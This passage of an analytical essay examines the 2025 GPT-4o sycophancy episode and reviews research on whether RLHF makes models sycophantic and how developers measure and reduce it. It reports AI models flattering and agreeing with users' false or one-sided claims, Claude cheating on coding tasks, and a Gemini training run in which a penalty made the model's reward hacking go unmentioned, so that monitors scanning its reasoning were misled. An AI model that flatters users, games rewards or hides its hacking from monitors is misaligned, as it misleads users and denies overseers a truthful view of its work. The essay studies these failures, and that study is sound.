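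Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that the behaviour embarrassed the companies, which kept trying to stop it. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, even though users who tested it had returned more often. A desire for growth explains why the company pushed its chatbot towards agreeableness, but doesn't so easily explain why the chatbot became more agreeable than a company worried about bad press and lawsuits would want.

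However, the return of GPT-4o weakens one part of their case. By 19 August, the date of their latest example of flattery, OpenAI had chosen to restore a model whose style some customers preferred. A company may be able to remove a behaviour but keep it because people are paying for it.

### A trade-off that never goes away

Lambert attributed the failure to the difficulty of preference tuning, which includes RLHF and other ways of shaping a chatbot's character. He called it "one of the unsolvable problems facing chatbots". Developers can't check how warm an assistant should be the way they can check a sum, and OpenAI has to choose one default for a huge number of people who want different things. A better personality can also make a model more useful for coding or research, but Lambert thought it extremely hard to separate those gains from traps that keep some users talking.

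He estimated that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to consider before the launch, and that nearly all looked good. He found it somewhat impressive that such accidents don't happen more often. He also wondered whether the withdrawn model might have been a far better assistant in most conversations and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate.

People may also want some flattery. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who used to lead Microsoft's Bing, as saying that people are "ridiculously sensitive" to fully honest opinions and that "sycophancy RLHF is needed". Encouragement has benefits too, although it may burden other people. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, reported that after the update he received at least ten times as many emails a day containing universal theories of intelligence and consciousness. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee,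 replied that it wasn't clear to him this was bad. Mowshowitz thought it might be fine if the extra theories were as good as the earlier ones, but was confident they weren't.

Lambert comes about as close as any prominent commentator to denying that this was an alignment failure, calling it "a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". But he also thought the model had over-optimised a reward based on users' ratings, and he linked thumbs-up data to "misaligned" behaviour, so his account describes a specification failure in less alarming language. A problem described as a trade-off can also be misalignment. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Goldman that an assistant should balance friendliness with honesty, and a paper he co-wrote classifies sycophancy as a form of misalignment.

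Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a good average isn't reassuring if the worst behaviour is bad enough. This fairly answers Lambert's suggestion about most conversations, though Lambert thought OpenAI had handled its response very well and wasn't asking for the update back. A deeper disagreement concerns control. In an ordinary trade-off, a developer chooses a point between bluntness and flattery and gets roughly what it chose. Yudkowsky would choose bluntness, which Mowshowitz thought the average user wouldn't like. But Yudkowsky doubts that developers can reliably get whichever point they choose, and Lambert's remark that useful charm is hard to separate from engagement traps gives that doubt some support.

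### What outsiders can't see

Pressman thought people were explaining too much with too little information. He said outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had been cheating on coding tasks, were taking all reasonable steps or being idiots. He thought this ignorance was a bigger problem than the behaviour itself, at least for now. Mowshowitz agreed that outsiders knew too little about the training, but thought OpenAI had disclosed enough about the launch decision to condemn it. He seems right, since the published account names the checks OpenAI ran and the warning it overruled, while its explanation of how the model became sycophantic is tentative and contains no measurements.

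Pressman did argue more generally that the ingredients of training already imply much of what a model will become, so a developer who thinks carefully about how the model will develop should rarely be baffled by the result. He accused people on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, of thinking only about the end point, where an AI has escaped every constraint, and ignoring how it gets there.

Pressman's argument challenges the claim that developers don't get what they train for, and GPT-4o's flattery is a good example for his side because people had predicted it. Cotra warned about sycophantic models in 2021. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Mowshowitz accepted that understanding training better would help a great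 deal now, but thought it would not be enough once models became much more capable. It is also easier to predict that rewarding approval will produce flattery than that a chatbot will tell a mechanic he has brought it to life.

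## Where the readings disagree and what the evidence shows

Much of the disagreement is about whether training on approval makes models sycophantic, whether OpenAI really tried to stop the sycophancy, whether developers can fix it, and whether a fault that everyone could see is any guide to more capable systems. Research since the rollback has made the most progress on the first question.

### Does training on approval make models sycophantic?

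Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful it is. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias like this makes a trained model more sycophantic than the model it started from. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, and they score a model by its average agreement, from 0 to 1, over prompts containing such beliefs. This definition leaves out praise for bad poems and business ideas, which was much of what people complained about in April 2025.

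In their analysis, training reweights the starting model's answers. If the starting model gives answer y with probability π(y) and the answer earns reward r(y), the trained model gives it with probability proportional to π(y)e^(βr(y)), where β measures how hard the developer optimises. Agreement becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(βr) across the starting model's answers. Under light training (a small β), this means that agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections.

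Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing answers always score half a point more than corrections. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β), so the model agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 4. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would agree 7% of the time at β = 4. The effect is much smaller when the model already assigns a high probability to correcting the claim.

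Average scores can mislead a developer who trains harder. In another invented case, every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth is charming enough to score 4. Corrections score higher on average, and with light training (β = 0.1) agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. With harder training (β = 1) it rises to 37%, because the charming answers become much more common.

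Shapira and colleagues then looked for this bias in real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each generated 64 replies endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score. Next, they had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the ones they kept became more sycophantic on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism. But the reward models scored corrections higher on most prompts, so training on human preferences doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic, although the RLHF-trained model they tested was more sycophantic than its predecessor.

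People prefer agreeable answers more strongly in some datasets than in others. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied three collections of human choices between answers. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. An AI grader, which matched the majority human label on 92% of a 299-item sample, scored how agreeable each answer was. In Anthropic's collection, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries.

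Many of the larger gaps occurred when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs button, because its voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own prompts. That fits Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues make the same conjecture but didn't test it, and the collections differ in other ways too.

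Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for 20 values they had picked as likely to favour sycophancy. Their instructions never mentioned sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model to score well on each rubric and, separately, on its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites. The difference was modest, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

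They also found that, without any further training, inappropriate agreement rose when a paragraph describing the user came just before the user's message. The average increase across 14 models was 7 percentage points, and every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so we can't tell from these figures how often this happens in practice, but they make OpenAI's suspicion about ChatGPT's memory more plausible.

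A developer may not notice that its feedback is bad. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and explain their choices, but sometimes swapped in the answer they had rejected. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the preferences reversed. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by less than one point. With half reversed, the data contained no useful information, and picking the highest-scoring answers was no better than picking at random. The reward model's scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from. The errors were mostly random, unlike a shared taste for flattery, so Wu's results help explain how a company could miss bad feedback but not why its model would flatter people.

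Together, these studies make OpenAI's explanation of the April update likely, but they don't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI could find out by repeating the training with and without that signal and keeping everything else the same.

### Did OpenAI try hard and fail?

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize the claim that AI companies "tried and failed" to stop the flattery. OpenAI had skipped obvious precautions before the launch, so only what it did afterwards can support the claim.

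OpenAI started with weak remedies, a new system prompt and a return to the March version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model on 7 August, acknowledges that changing a system prompt has a more limited effect than changing post-training. It describes post-training against sycophancy for GPT-5 but doesn't mention any for the GPT-4o that remained in use. OpenAI had promised in April to refine its training techniques, so it may also have retrained GPT-4o during the summer. If it didn't, Sotala's July examples don't test whether retraining works.

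The flattery that Yudkowsky and Soares cite from 19 August is more relevant, because GPT-5 had been out for twelve days. GPT-5 hadn't solved the problem. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that its sycophancy "still isn't great", though he counted the improvement as one of its few real advantages over GPT-4o. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves quote OpenAI's report that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic replies by more than half. They include it in a note to show that OpenAI had tried, but it is also evidence that trying worked, at least partly. It would be fairer to say that OpenAI tried late and partly succeeded, a little over three months after the rollback.

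Yudkowsky and Soares want the premise to support two conclusions: that AI systems have drives that developers struggle to control, and that AI companies aren't up to the job of solving alignment, which they take up in a later chapter of their book. What OpenAI did in 2025 supports the second conclusion better than the first. It launched without the relevant test and then fell back on a version its staff distrusted, which shows that a leading developer can handle a known problem badly. That should worry anyone who expects the same companies to build much more powerful systems, but it doesn't show that flattery is hard to remove.

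OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the sycophancy score of every version of ChatGPT between April and August 2025, and what it changed in each. If the scores barely changed after several rounds of retraining against flattery, "tried and failed" would be a good description. If they fell as soon as OpenAI trained against flattery, the problem was mostly that it hadn't tried sooner.

### Can developers fix it?

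Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over corrections. In the earlier example with a half-point advantage for agreement, λ is half a point and the model goes on agreeing 20% of the time. They prove that, of all the policies that meet this condition, the one this penalty produces stays closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

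The guarantee is limited because the original 20% remains. Using the method also requires knowing which claims are false and having a detector that can distinguish neutrality from a soft endorsement. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach a model to exploit the detector's mistakes. They didn't test the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy.

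OpenAI took a related approach with GPT-5, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. It reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to draw out sycophancy fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The system card lists scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying users.

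The live results are reassuring because OpenAI didn't choose those prompts. But the baseline was the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI withdrew in April, so the figures don't show how much GPT-5 improved on the withdrawn version. If OpenAI used the same kind of grader for the training reward and the tests, Adler's worry that a model learns to avoid only obvious flattery also applies to these scores. OpenAI didn't report a check by independent human judges alongside them.

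A later model can also lose part of an improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance. These tests don't measure sycophancy directly, but they cover some of the kinds of conversation that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

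Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary use, drawing on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of these advice conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical relationship case, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

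Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Anthropic says people pushed back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations against an average of 15% elsewhere. That difference can't be the main reason for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. If pushback adds 9 percentage points wherever it occurs, six more cases per hundred conversations raise the rate by only about half a point. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in arguments about relationships, or the one-sided stories matter more.

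Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial relationship conversations for training. It then tested the new models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which older versions of Claude had already been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other kinds of advice. The improvement on other advice is some evidence against the whack-a-mole prediction, since a patch that hides one symptom shouldn't do much for the others. But Anthropic changed many things between the two models and doesn't claim that the new training data caused either improvement.

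Anthropic's 25% and 38% don't show that Claude is more sycophantic than GPT-5. OpenAI's offline test scored single replies to prompts chosen to provoke flattery, while Anthropic scored entire real conversations. The companies also used different graders and definitions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave models from several companies the same test. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models were near zero, so current training methods can evidently remove nearly all the sycophancy that this test detects. The newest models tested were Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. At about the same time, Anthropic found a sycophancy rate of 25% in relationship conversations. That difference is hard to explain unless long conversations with real people bring out behaviour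 that a single invented message doesn't. A better test would follow models through long conversations in which users argue back, and an outside group would keep the conversations secret from developers so that they couldn't train on them.

### Does a visible failure tell us about more capable systems?

The April failure was easy to recover from because users noticed it almost at once and OpenAI could go back to the previous model. A more capable system might do damage that nobody can reverse, or behave well until it has the opportunity to act differently. GPT-4o did neither, so its flattery can't show that future systems will.

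Yudkowsky would probably accept this but not be much reassured. In his 2022 list, he argued that developers must align a dangerously capable system on the first critical attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. OpenAI wrote after the rollback that its tests won't catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems. Learning from real-world use is a sensible way to improve a chatbot's tone, but it depends on people surviving the mistakes.

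We are also more likely to hear about obvious failures. The extreme version of GPT-4o caused an outcry within days, while the milder version that replaced it stayed in use for months. An even subtler failure might never make the news. We therefore can't infer much from the speed of the rollback about how quickly developers find faults in general.

The evidence on whether more capable models are more sycophantic is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which larger models tended to be more sycophantic. However, GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o and less sycophantic on OpenAI's test. Developers had begun to train against sycophancy by then, so the earlier trend may hold only without such training.

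Google reported a more direct test of the worry about hidden symptoms. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

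If the 26% rise fairly measures the increase in hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the beginning. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have thought it was improving a great deal. In a comparable run where the training signal didn't depend on the reasoning, the model's discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty made the model talk less about its hacks, but doesn't show that it made the model hack more.

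Yudkowsky and Soares warned that training can suppress a visible symptom and leave its source in place, as happened in Google's result. But that result doesn't fully apply to flattery. The cheating continued after the model stopped mentioning it, but telling deluded people they are geniuses is itself harmful, so a model that stops doing it has stopped the harm. Google's result would be a closer parallel if GPT-5 had learned to replace obvious praise with flattery too subtle for OpenAI's grader to detect, and the published scores can't rule that out.

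The run was also small and not part of any production model, and the figures don't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. Training penalised certain words, and those words became rarer. Tworek, who thinks models faithfully learn what developers reward, could cite this as support for his view. Google could see what had happened because it also measured the solutions themselves, which the penalty didn't directly target. A separate measure like this may become harder to obtain when models produce work that people can't easily check.

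The same design would work for sycophancy. Developers could penalise the flattery that an automatic grader detects, ask independent people to look for subtler flattery that it misses, and repeat the experiment with increasingly capable models. If subtle flattery grew as obvious flattery disappeared, and grew faster in more capable models, GPT-4o would look much more like an early warning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, could help to explain such a result, because it sets out a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.
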